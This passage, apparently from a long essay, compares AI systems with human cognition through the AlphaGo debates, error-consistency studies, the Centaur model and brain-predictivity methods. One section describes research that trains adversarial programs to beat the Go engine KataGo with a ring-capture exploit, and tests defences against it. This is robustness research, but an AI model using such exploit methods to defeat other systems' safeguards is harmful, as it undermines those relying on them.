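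The match with children's errors was also far less informative than it looked, because the training schedule the researchers chose was likely to produce the same pattern of errors in many kinds of network.

### The LessWrong dispute over Go

In the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), the commenter who said that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much" gave two examples. When programs beat professionals at checkers and chess, people thought that searching through combinations of moves was the foundation of intelligence and that only better rules of thumb were missing. Those programs couldn't yet play Go, but Go players don't have a different cortical algorithm from chess players. Later, programs using Monte Carlo tree search played Go as well as strong amateurs. Professionals don't have a different cortical algorithm from amateurs either, so by the same reasoning those programs should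 already have been touching the foundations of intelligence.

The chess example is fair, as Simon's and Hofstadter's expectations show. The amateur Go example is weaker. Yudkowsky's argument depended on the method as well as the level of play. Earlier Go programs judged positions largely by playing out random games, whereas AlphaGo had learned to judge them, so he could consistently count AlphaGo as evidence and not the earlier programs. Still, the objection does establish that people had previously been confident about which ability was the foundation, and had been wrong.

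Another commenter answered that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other thought. Networks had recently become very good at vision, so the commenter took their success at Go as a sign that superhuman ability at everything was getting near. The sceptic replied that a laptop also uses the same circuitry to run a spreadsheet and a video game.

The laptop comparison weakens the argument as the other commenter first put it, because shared circuitry doesn't determine which program is running. But people have to write a laptop's programs, whereas the cortex learns its abilities. If one learning procedure gives people both vision and Go, and another gives machines both, that similarity is more interesting than shared hardware. It is still only a similarity in which tasks they can learn, and doesn't show that the procedures themselves are alike. In 2016 machines had also learned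 few such tasks. The sceptic said networks matched human vision only on specific tasks with large sets of labelled pictures, though the other commenter disputed this.

A third participant in the thread thought Go was no more a sign of near-term AI than the 2012 image-recognition results had been. The participant thought both showed that a network can learn any well-specified task given enough training data, and that the next hurdle was learning less well-specified tasks from less data. This view is not about the brain, but it predicts many of the same later successes as Yudkowsky's view.

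### How surprising AlphaGo was

Part of Yudkowsky's argument was that the result came at least a decade early, and earlier forecasts gave this some support. Nick Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, also expected a long wait.

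Some people had expected superhuman Go within a few years. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, points out that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously. About a year before AlphaGo was announced, he asked Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, how long it would take, and Bowling said five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted four years, which was one year off. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, wrote a year before the announcement that Go programs were not yet superhuman "but getting close".

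Brundage also argued that measurements of the jump should allow for hardware, data and effort. In DeepMind's own tests, the program's rating ranged from about 2,200 points to well over 3,000 depending on the hardware, the difference between an amateur and a professional. The smallest version would have ranked only slightly above the best earlier programs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project. One or two people at Facebook, also using neural networks, had recently raised their own program by two or three amateur grades in a few months. Brundage still found the result impressive, but thought these facts should make it at least slightly less surprising.

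People later disagreed about what forecasters had expected from the match against Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance, and that he had not disagreed. Another LessWrong user found that on the eve of the match, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had AlphaGo at 65 per cent and Metaculus had it at 64, and that both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Yudkowsky replied that these sites were open to everyone, whereas he remembered the figure for superforecasters, and he linked to one such forecast. He may be right about that group, but the wider crowd expected AlphaGo to win. Most of the surprise had come in January, with the news about Fan Hui.

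Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written after the second game of the match, he suggested that a truly superhuman player might look evenly matched with its opponent to human observers until it won. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that this had at least partly invalidated the post.

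Both sides give the surprise more attention than it deserves as evidence about the brain. A larger team with more computers can succeed early whether or not its program works like a person. A result that beats the trend is better evidence about how fast AI is progressing, though Brundage's corrections still apply.

### AlphaGo Zero and the debate with Hanson

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which used one network instead of AlphaGo's two and learned without human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of a long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the possibility that one AI system could rapidly outgrow the abilities of the rest of the world.

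As Yudkowsky remembered the debate, Hanson had doubted that a mind's basic design, or "architecture", mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many suppliers. AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessor without using centuries of human Go knowledge. It also had a simpler design and came from a single laboratory. Yudkowsky accepted that the program was clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if even general AI would progress slowly and need many specialised parts, a narrow system without whatever makes humans general should not have progressed as AlphaGo Zero did.

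Hanson replied that computer scientists have always found simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and, in many fields, linear regression for making predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools, so finding another was little evidence about whether a few would ever be enough. He thought the complexity of broad, capable systems would be better evidence.

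Some readers thought Hanson had treated weak evidence as no evidence. The complexity in earlier game programs was in their specialised knowledge of the game, and AlphaGo Zero replaced much of that knowledge with learning. This is at least weak evidence against the need for complicated combinations. But Hanson was right that the strength of this evidence depends on whether learning also replaces specialised knowledge in broad systems, which a result in Go could not show.

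In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader expected the method to extend to chess with almost no changes. Another, writing as gjm, thought a conventional program such as Stockfish would simply search deeper. Within two months DeepMind published AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It beat Stockfish at chess while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

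Gjm was not fully persuaded and made a rough calculation. AlphaZero had perhaps 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power, or about 12 doublings. If each doubling were worth 20 rating points, Stockfish with the same power would gain about 240 points, enough to do slightly better against the old Stockfish than AlphaZero had. The best chess program might therefore still be one without a neural network. That guess held only until 2020, when Stockfish's developers gave it a small neural network to score positions and it became stronger on ordinary processors.

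AlphaZero was thus a real first step beyond Go, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and all three games have fixed rules and no hidden information. Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage had distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from general methods for building general systems, and warned that progress on the first need not bring much progress on the second.

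Language models, the broad systems that came later, partly support both sides. Their basic design has stayed fairly simple while their abilities have grown, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and AlphaGo Zero used no such accumulated knowledge. One reader anticipated this in 2017, observing that everything about Go can be worked out from the board and the rules, whereas any general AI would have to get most of its knowledge from people.

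### The next sign and the sceptic's list

Yudkowsky's possible next sign was a jump in programming. He meant only that machines would do things people had thought impossibly difficult for AI, not that they would reach human-level programming.

In 2021 OpenAI tested its Codex model on 164 short programming problems, each with a written description and a set of hidden checks. Codex solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Progress since then has been fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026 METR's estimate for an early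 version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

The gains in practical output are smaller. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Yudkowsky therefore deserves credit for the ability he named. He was less clearly right that it would arrive suddenly, because METR's figures look more like repeated doubling than a single jump. The success came through language models trained on vast amounts of text and code, but this different route doesn't count against him, since he had said that deep learning need not be the final algorithm and that the general background was what alarmed him. The reader who thought that networks could learn any well-specified task with enough data would have expected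 much the same, so the progress in programming barely favours either view. It also neither strengthens nor weakens the comparison with the cortex.

The sceptic in the LessWrong thread had listed abilities that no neural network then had without massive task-specific engineering, and said that the gap was more than a matter of scale or architectural details. The first was *one-shot learning*, learning from a single example. In 2020, GPT-3 could already do this for many tasks if the user put one worked example in the prompt. Its design, the transformer, dated from 2017. Whether that counts as an architectural detail is arguable, but much of the ability clearly came from scale.

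Another was learning from weak supervision, where the learner gets little guidance about what it should have done. Language models learn mostly from text that nobody has labelled. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek went further and trained a model to reason by rewarding it only for correct final answers in the required format, without showing it how to reach them. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. This method requires problems whose answers a computer can check, so it doesn't cover every kind of weak supervision.

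The sceptic's remaining item, learning in a changing environment, has held up best. Another participant illustrated the difficulty with the American economy, where the amount of relevant data anyone can collect is limited if data from the 1950s no longer apply. Models can now adapt within a session. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September on its standard set-up. Adapting within a session is different from learning for months without losing earlier skills. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that models still lacked this continual learning.

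The list was accurate about the networks of 2016 but a poor guide to how long their gaps would last. A sceptic in Communications of the ACM had been more careful, calling success at Go a great accomplishment that was "quite far from everything" and naming exploration as one of several problems still to solve.

### Why these cases give no success rate

Someone might count chess, the past tense and Go as three failed inferences from a narrow success, and conclude that such inferences usually fail. Three cases are far too few for this. If each inference had the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the probability that all three would fail is

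$$(1-p)^3$$

With *p* = 0.6, the probability of three failures is 0.064, or about one in sixteen, so they could happen by bad luck even if most such inferences were right. If we count Go as a success because the jump in programming came, the observed success rate is one in three, with the usual 95 per cent confidence interval running from about 1 to 91 per cent.

The cases are also not a random sample. Historians write about chess partly because the expectations were bold and the result disappointing, and few people would record a modest inference that turned out to be right. The cases are not independent either. The failure in chess had already changed Yudkowsky's inference, since he knew about it and explicitly excluded Deep Blue from his signs.

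Hofstadter's inference was about general intelligence, Rumelhart and McClelland's was about whether children use a rule, and Yudkowsky's was about learning algorithms and how much time was left. Hofstadter's prediction was definite enough for a single match to refute it. Yudkowsky gave no date, so a critic could have called him wrong in 2019, before any language model could program, and a supporter can call him right in 2026.

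## Behavioural experiments on errors and learning

Every correct method of subtraction gives 14 for 52 − 38, so a teacher can learn little from a right answer about how a pupil worked it out. A pupil who answers 26 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and a second pupil who answers 26 has probably made the same mistake. Wrong answers depend much more on the method than right answers do, so a shared error is usually stronger evidence of a shared method than a shared right answer is.

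Two systems can also make the same errors for reasons other than working alike. Almost anyone will fail to recognise a badly blurred photograph, and two networks trained on the same flawed examples may learn the same mistakes. The past-tense network made errors like children's largely because of its training schedule. Researchers therefore need to measure how far two systems' errors agree and consider what else could have caused the agreement.

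### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed such a measure for comparing people with networks. *Error consistency* is the extent to which two systems get the same items right and the same items wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree:

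$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. The systems' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement they would reach by chance if their errors were unrelated. A score of 1 means they miss the same items, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

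Suppose a person and a network each label 100 pictures, and the person gets 80 right. The table shows the score for several possible results.

| Network's correct answers | Pictures both miss | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

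Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the score, κ, as a rate of copying. When two systems are equally accurate, κ is the proportion of results that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce their agreement. For example, κ would be 0.50 if the network copied the person's result on half the pictures.

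In the last row, the person also made all five of the network's mistakes, yet the score is only 0.35 because the network is more accurate. With those two accuracies, no other pattern of errors could have given a higher score. A network that is much more or much less accurate than people will therefore get a low score whatever method it uses.

The measure also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a cat's silhouette for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing. Even perfect agreement would not prove a shared algorithm. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

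### People and image networks

The 2020 study compared people with 16 standard image-recognition networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

On these mixed pictures, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The team also tested CORnet-S, which its designers had called the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. They had given it recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, in imitation of the visual cortex. Its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so the brain-inspired design had not made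 its errors more like people's.

Some of this gap may come from the accuracy problem. Networks of that generation relied heavily on texture, but the researchers counted the shape as the right answer. If a person is right on 80 per cent of such pictures and a network on 20 per cent, κ cannot exceed 0.12. These accuracies are illustrative, but they show that a score of 0.07 need not mean the errors are unrelated. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes the low scores at least partly to large differences in accuracy. Relying on texture where people rely on shape is still a real difference in how the two recognise objects, but the score doesn't separate it from other differences.

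A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise, and gave the same pictures to 52 networks. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, but two people's errors were still more alike than a network's and a person's.

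On twelve of the image sets, the errors of networks that coped better with the alterations were no more like people's errors. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, was one of the most human-like networks. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, was more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency with them.

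This study also helps explain why networks with quite different designs agreed so closely. Two networks of the same design, trained on very different sets of pictures, agreed less than two networks of different designs trained on the same set. Agreement between networks can therefore come from shared training data. The same could be true of agreement between a network and people, if the network learned from pictures people took and labels people wrote.

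Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and found that people agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. But many of the differences between individual networks were too small to distinguish from noise. Even with 400 pictures, the margin of uncertainty can be about 0.2 wide, so they recommend using at least 1,000. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer and harder set of altered pictures, still produced agreement scores between people and networks of only 0.15 to 0.45.

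The latest results include some much closer matches to human errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 silhouettes that ten people had labelled in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these reached 0.489, the average error consistency between two people. All four were commercial models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Accuracy was a poor guide to how human a model's errors were.

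So it is no longer true that every image model makes distinctly unhuman errors. But the test used only 80 pictures, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, and silhouettes were already among the easier cases for networks in 2021. The pictures and the human answers have also been public for years, so the commercial models may have been trained on some of them. Models that resembled people on silhouettes did not reliably resemble them on the study's other tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three colours. Athreya and Malladi say that agreement in behaviour does not imply human-like internal mechanisms.

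### Weak opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test it for odd mistakes, but they can test KataGo, a free program that also combines a neural network with tree search, learns mainly by playing against itself, and is much stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

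Researchers froze KataGo's weights, so that it could not learn from its defeats, and trained a second program, the *adversary*, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary, though many Go players would not accept that as a real win.

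A later adversary won by capturing stones. It lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, and then it surrounds the ring. In Go, connected stones, including rings, are captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to them, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won most games even when KataGo searched more, running ten million simulations per move.

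The adversaries are poor at Go in general. Gleave told Nature in 2024 that he and his colleagues had beaten them fairly easily. People can also use the ring strategy. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add hand-made positions containing such rings to its training. A newly trained adversary still beat the program in 91 per cent of games. For the second, the team alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other, but after several rounds a fresh adversary won 81 per cent of games. The third replaced KataGo's usual kind of network with a vision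 transformer, which combines information from distant parts of the board more directly. An adversary trained against this program won 78 per cent.

The defences helped against attacks the programs had already met, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The weakness remained when the network design changed, so the old design cannot be its only cause. Training by self-play is another plausible cause, because the vision transformer also learned that way and a program that plays itself may rarely meet an opponent who builds rings on purpose.

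These experiments are better evidence about KataGo's mechanism than any number of its wins. An ordinary club player can count the empty points around a ring of stones. If KataGo judged the safety of groups the way people do, it should almost never lose a large ring in this way, given its strength. It probably uses a method that gives the same answers as the human one in ordinary games but different answers in positions that self-play rarely produces. This is evidence against a shared algorithm for judging whether stones are safe, but KataGo and human masters could still have other parts of their play in common.

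Nobody has searched for human weaknesses as thoroughly as for KataGo's. That would mean training a program through millions of games against a professional who forgets each one, and it might find an equally embarrassing weakness. But a real professional would stop falling for the ring after a few losses, while KataGo would lose to it indefinitely because its weights are frozen.

### Performance and competence

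Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, set out conditions for comparisons of this kind in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows or can do, and *performance*, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who muddles a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, people and machines may behave differently on a test because one of them faces a restriction unrelated to the ability being tested.

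Firestone proposes three remedies. Researchers can give machines human limits. For example, human eyes see sharply only near the centre of gaze, while a network receives the whole picture in equal detail. Researchers can also give people the limits that machines have. Where no single test suits both, they can give each a suitable version, as psychologists do when they compare animal species.

His own work with Zhenglong Zhou illustrates the second remedy. Image networks report with great confidence that some meaningless patterns show a definite object, an answer people would never give if asked what they see. But a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice and asked them to guess the machine's label, participants picked it at a rate well above chance. The 2021 study of altered pictures applied the same principle to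 viewing time. Most of the networks process a picture in a single pass, while people given more time can look again, so the study showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds and then covered it with a noise pattern.

The way researchers select test items can also create a difference between people and networks. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last small crop, people's accuracy fell by 0.71 on average, while that of computer-vision programs fell by 0.14. Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked. But they had chosen the crops at the point where people failed. According to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), the difference disappeared when a network's crops came from the point where the network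 failed.

A similar argument concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and the language model GPT-3.5 still predicted the false belief. He doubted that such models had a theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a later study by Pi and colleagues in which many of these errors disappeared once the prompt stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. The models had apparently failed to work out what transparency implies, which is different from being unable to represent a belief.

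Keller and Eisenmann reasonably object to concluding from a few failures that a model lacks an ability altogether, because abilities come in degrees. But performance can also overstate competence. GPT-4's high scores on published theory-of-mind tests may be partly due to the tests appearing in its training data. On newly written tests, it scored about ten percentage points below people in one study and about the same as six-year-olds in another.

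KataGo's failure is hard to explain away on Firestone's grounds. It receives the same board position as its opponent, plays by the same rules and has far more computing power than a person needs to notice the danger. It has no opportunity to learn between games, which explains why it keeps losing but not why it misjudged the ring in the first place.

### How much practice a player needs

Systems can also be compared by how they learn a skill. Nielsen observed that people learn from far fewer examples than AlphaGo needed, but this was disputed in the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo*. AlphaGo's first stage of training used about 160,000 human games, with 29 million positions. One participant thought a top professional might have seen about as many.

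One participant estimated that a 30-year-old Go professional would have played or read through between 100,000 and 1 million games. This assumed 40 hours a week for 20 years, or 40,000 hours in all, with about an hour to play a game but perhaps only five minutes to read through a published one. Another participant objected that even 100,000 games in ten years would be 27 a day. A third also thought 100,000 too high, because professionals spend much of their time on commentaries, set problems and standard openings, and suggested tens of thousands.

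The higher figure doesn't fit the participant's assumptions. In 40,000 hours, a professional could play 40,000 hour-long games, or skim 480,000 published ones while doing nothing else. The true number of games is probably between these, which at 200 moves a game would be between 8 million and 96 million positions.

AlphaGo also learned from games against itself. Its policy network played about 1.3 million of them, and its value network trained on one position from each of 30 million more. AlphaGo needed at least 65 times as many games as the professional. Its networks learned from at most about 315 million positions, which is between 3 and 40 times the professional's total. Positions are probably the fairer unit, because most of the 30 million games contributed only one position and the result.

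AlphaGo Zero allows a simpler comparison because it used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in a three-day training run. DeepMind reported that after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At a steady pace, that would be about 2.5 million games, or between 5 and 60 times the professional's total.

Even this comparison does not isolate the learning method. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas a professional has teachers and centuries of accumulated theory, and even a child who takes up Go can already see, plan and understand explanations. The gap in the amount of practice favours the view that people learn differently, but it is small enough that differences in teaching and prior knowledge might account for much of it.

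DeepMind also measured how often AlphaGo Zero's network, before any search, gave the highest probability to the move a human professional had played. Gavin, a blogger, reads the figure as about 50 per cent at best. He infers that even top players choose a worse move at least half the time, since AlphaGo Zero is so much stronger. This inference doesn't follow, because several moves in a position may be equally good.

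Fifty per cent agreement is rather high for a network that had never seen a human game and often had more than 200 legal moves to choose from, and it suggests some convergence between the network and human players. However, many moves in Go are close to forced, such as rescuing a large group under attack, and any strong player will find them by whatever method they use. Agreement on those moves is therefore weak evidence that the network and humans choose moves in the same way. To learn more about mechanism, a researcher would have to measure agreement separately in positions where strong players have a real choice.

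### A model trained to predict human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues created a model called Centaur by *fine-tuning* Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised data. They used Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments on memory, gambling, learning from reward and several other subjects. The transcripts record more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, and Centaur learned to predict what each participant would choose next.

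The team tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. They scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the models psychologists had designed for each experiment averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 64, 57 and 56 per cent for a typical choice. Centaur's predictions were clearly better, but much human behaviour remained unpredicted.

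Centaur also handled experiments that differed from its training data. In one, participants searched for treasure by choosing between magic carpets instead of the usual spaceships. Another offered three options where the training data had included only two. A third tested logical reasoning, which was absent from Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original Llama in all three, so it had learned more than a list of responses to familiar experiments.

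Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues argued in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that predicting people's behaviour well does not explain how they think. Science reported that they had tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to produce reaction times of one millisecond. Human minds do not work like that, which suggests that Centaur reproduces people's choices without the limits that shape them.

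Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University made a related criticism. They removed the instructions from some of the experiments, or replaced them with instructions to do something else, and found that Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices fairly well. A person given different instructions would behave differently, so Centaur seems to have relied partly on statistical patterns in the sequence of answers.

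Binz and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They presented Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition and as a tool for finding one. In one example, they took an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They used a second language model to generate a simple rule that the participants might be following. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly, and used them to improve the rule. The improved rule predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist can understand it.

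This is a good use for Centaur, but it supports Bowers's point about where the explanation comes from. The simple rule is a hypothesis about how people decide, and Centaur shows how much such a hypothesis still has to predict. Centaur's accuracy is weak evidence that it shares a mechanism with people, because its makers trained it to match human behaviour, as AlphaGo's makers did with its policy network.

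### Tests of imitation in 2026

A test of whether a model does more than imitate needs a task that cannot be solved by copying past behaviour. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to build one from the papers of 217 AI researchers. They gave language models a researcher's earlier papers and asked them to work through a problem from that researcher's most recent topic as the researcher would have. Because the topic was new, a model would have to do more than repeat the researcher's favourite methods and pick up something more general, such as a habit of looking for the cause of a problem in the data.

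Three senior doctoral students judged 100 outputs from each of two models, GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model Qwen-3, under each of two conditions. When the models had seen only papers on earlier topics, the judges rated 2 per cent of GPT-5.1's outputs as a successful transfer of the researcher's way of thinking, and none of Qwen-3's. When the models had seen other papers on the new topic, the judges rated 4 per cent of GPT-5.1's outputs and 1 per cent of Qwen-3's as successful. They classed most of the rest as imitation or as failed attempts to go beyond it.

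The models scored higher when given the right researcher's papers than when given a stranger's, although another language model, GPT-5-nano, assigned those scores. The human judges agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.43).

The test is also extremely hard. The judges did not rate any attempts by people, and an experienced scientist might do badly if asked to reproduce a colleague's thinking on an unfamiliar problem, despite sharing a cognitive architecture with that colleague. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these models cannot yet take on a particular person's way of thinking, but much weaker evidence about whether they think as people in general do.

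## Brain recordings compared with network activity

Neuroscientists can also compare a network with a brain by measuring brain predictivity, which is how well the network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. For several years, the networks that did best at a task also tended to predict brain activity best. If this link held in general, a gain in capability would itself be evidence that a network had become more like the brain. But the link has weakened in newer networks, and in some studies of vision it has reversed.

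### Regression and the noise ceiling

Researchers usually measure brain predictivity with regression. Suppose a monkey looks at 1,000 pictures while an electrode records from one site in its visual cortex. The researcher shows the same pictures to a network and notes the activity of every unit in one layer. Using 800 of the pictures, she finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the units as close as possible to the recorded responses:

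$$\hat{y}_i = b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the activity of unit *j* for picture *i*, $w_j$ is that unit's weight, *b* is a constant, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted response. She then keeps the weights fixed, predicts the responses to the other 200 pictures, and correlates these predictions with the recordings. She does this for every site and layer, and typically reports the layer that predicted best.

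The held-out pictures are essential because a layer often has more units than the experiment has inputs. One widely used set of brain scans covers 384 sentences, while a layer of the language model GPT-2 XL produces 1,600 numbers for each sentence. With that many weights to adjust, a regression can fit the scans for the sentences it was trained on almost perfectly, even if the network has nothing in common with the brain.

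Recordings are also noisy. The same site responds somewhat differently each time the monkey sees the same picture, and no model can predict that variation. Researchers therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best correlation that the data allow, from repeated recordings or from how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. They divide the raw correlation by the ceiling. With a raw correlation of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.60, the normalised score is

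$$\frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

A score of 0.75 means that the network accounts for 56 per cent (0.75²) of the variation that a perfect model could explain, not 75 per cent, because explained variation is proportional to the square of the correlation. It doesn't mean that the network works like three-quarters of the brain, or that three-quarters of its units have counterparts there. The table gives the same figures for other cases.

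| Raw correlation | Ceiling | Normalised score | Share of all variation | Share of explainable variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The first two rows differ only in the estimated ceiling, so a network's score can rise by 15 points without any improvement in its predictions. In the last row, a network with a perfect score explains a tenth of what the scanner recorded.

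### Comparing patterns of similarity

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares brain and network activity without fitting any weights. For every pair of inputs, the researcher measures how much the brain's activity patterns differ, for example as 1 minus their correlation, and records the differences in a table. She makes a second table from the network's activity in the same way and correlates the two tables.

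Suppose the inputs are a cat, a dog and a lorry. In the brain, the difference is 0.2 between cat and dog, 0.8 between dog and lorry, and 0.9 between cat and lorry. In the network, the corresponding figures are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. The cat and the dog are the most similar pair in both, but the animal further from the lorry is the cat in the brain and the dog in the network. The rank correlation between the two sets of differences is 0.5.

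With regression, a researcher can find a small brain-like part of a layer and give everything else a weight near zero. RSA usually weights every unit equally, so the features that a network represents most strongly dominate the result. *Representation Biases* (2026) warns that these are not always the features that matter most to the computation. Networks tend to represent a feature more strongly if it is simple or common in the training data. A network can therefore get a low RSA score despite a real similarity to the brain, or a high regression score even though much of its activity has no counterpart there.

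### When better networks predicted the brain better

The best-known early result concerns inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of monkeys viewing 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as boats and faces, against unrelated backgrounds. The team then tested thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole picture.

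Networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among those optimised for recognition without any neural data. A larger network, also built only to recognise objects, explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation at a typical site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

Yamins and colleagues also tested how well a hypothetical *ideal observer*, given only each picture's category, could predict IT activity. It did better than chance but significantly worse than their network, so the network's match to IT was not just a by-product of getting the categories right. They concluded that performance and a layered design together explained the match. However, they had chosen this family of designs for its biological plausibility, so the correlation doesn't show that every system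 that recognises objects will resemble IT cortex.

This approach led to Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks models on data from dozens of brain and behavioural experiments. Martin Schrimpf, one of its creators, then applied the method to language in *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings. For two sets, people read passages or listened to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For the third, people read single sentences while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its electrical activity.

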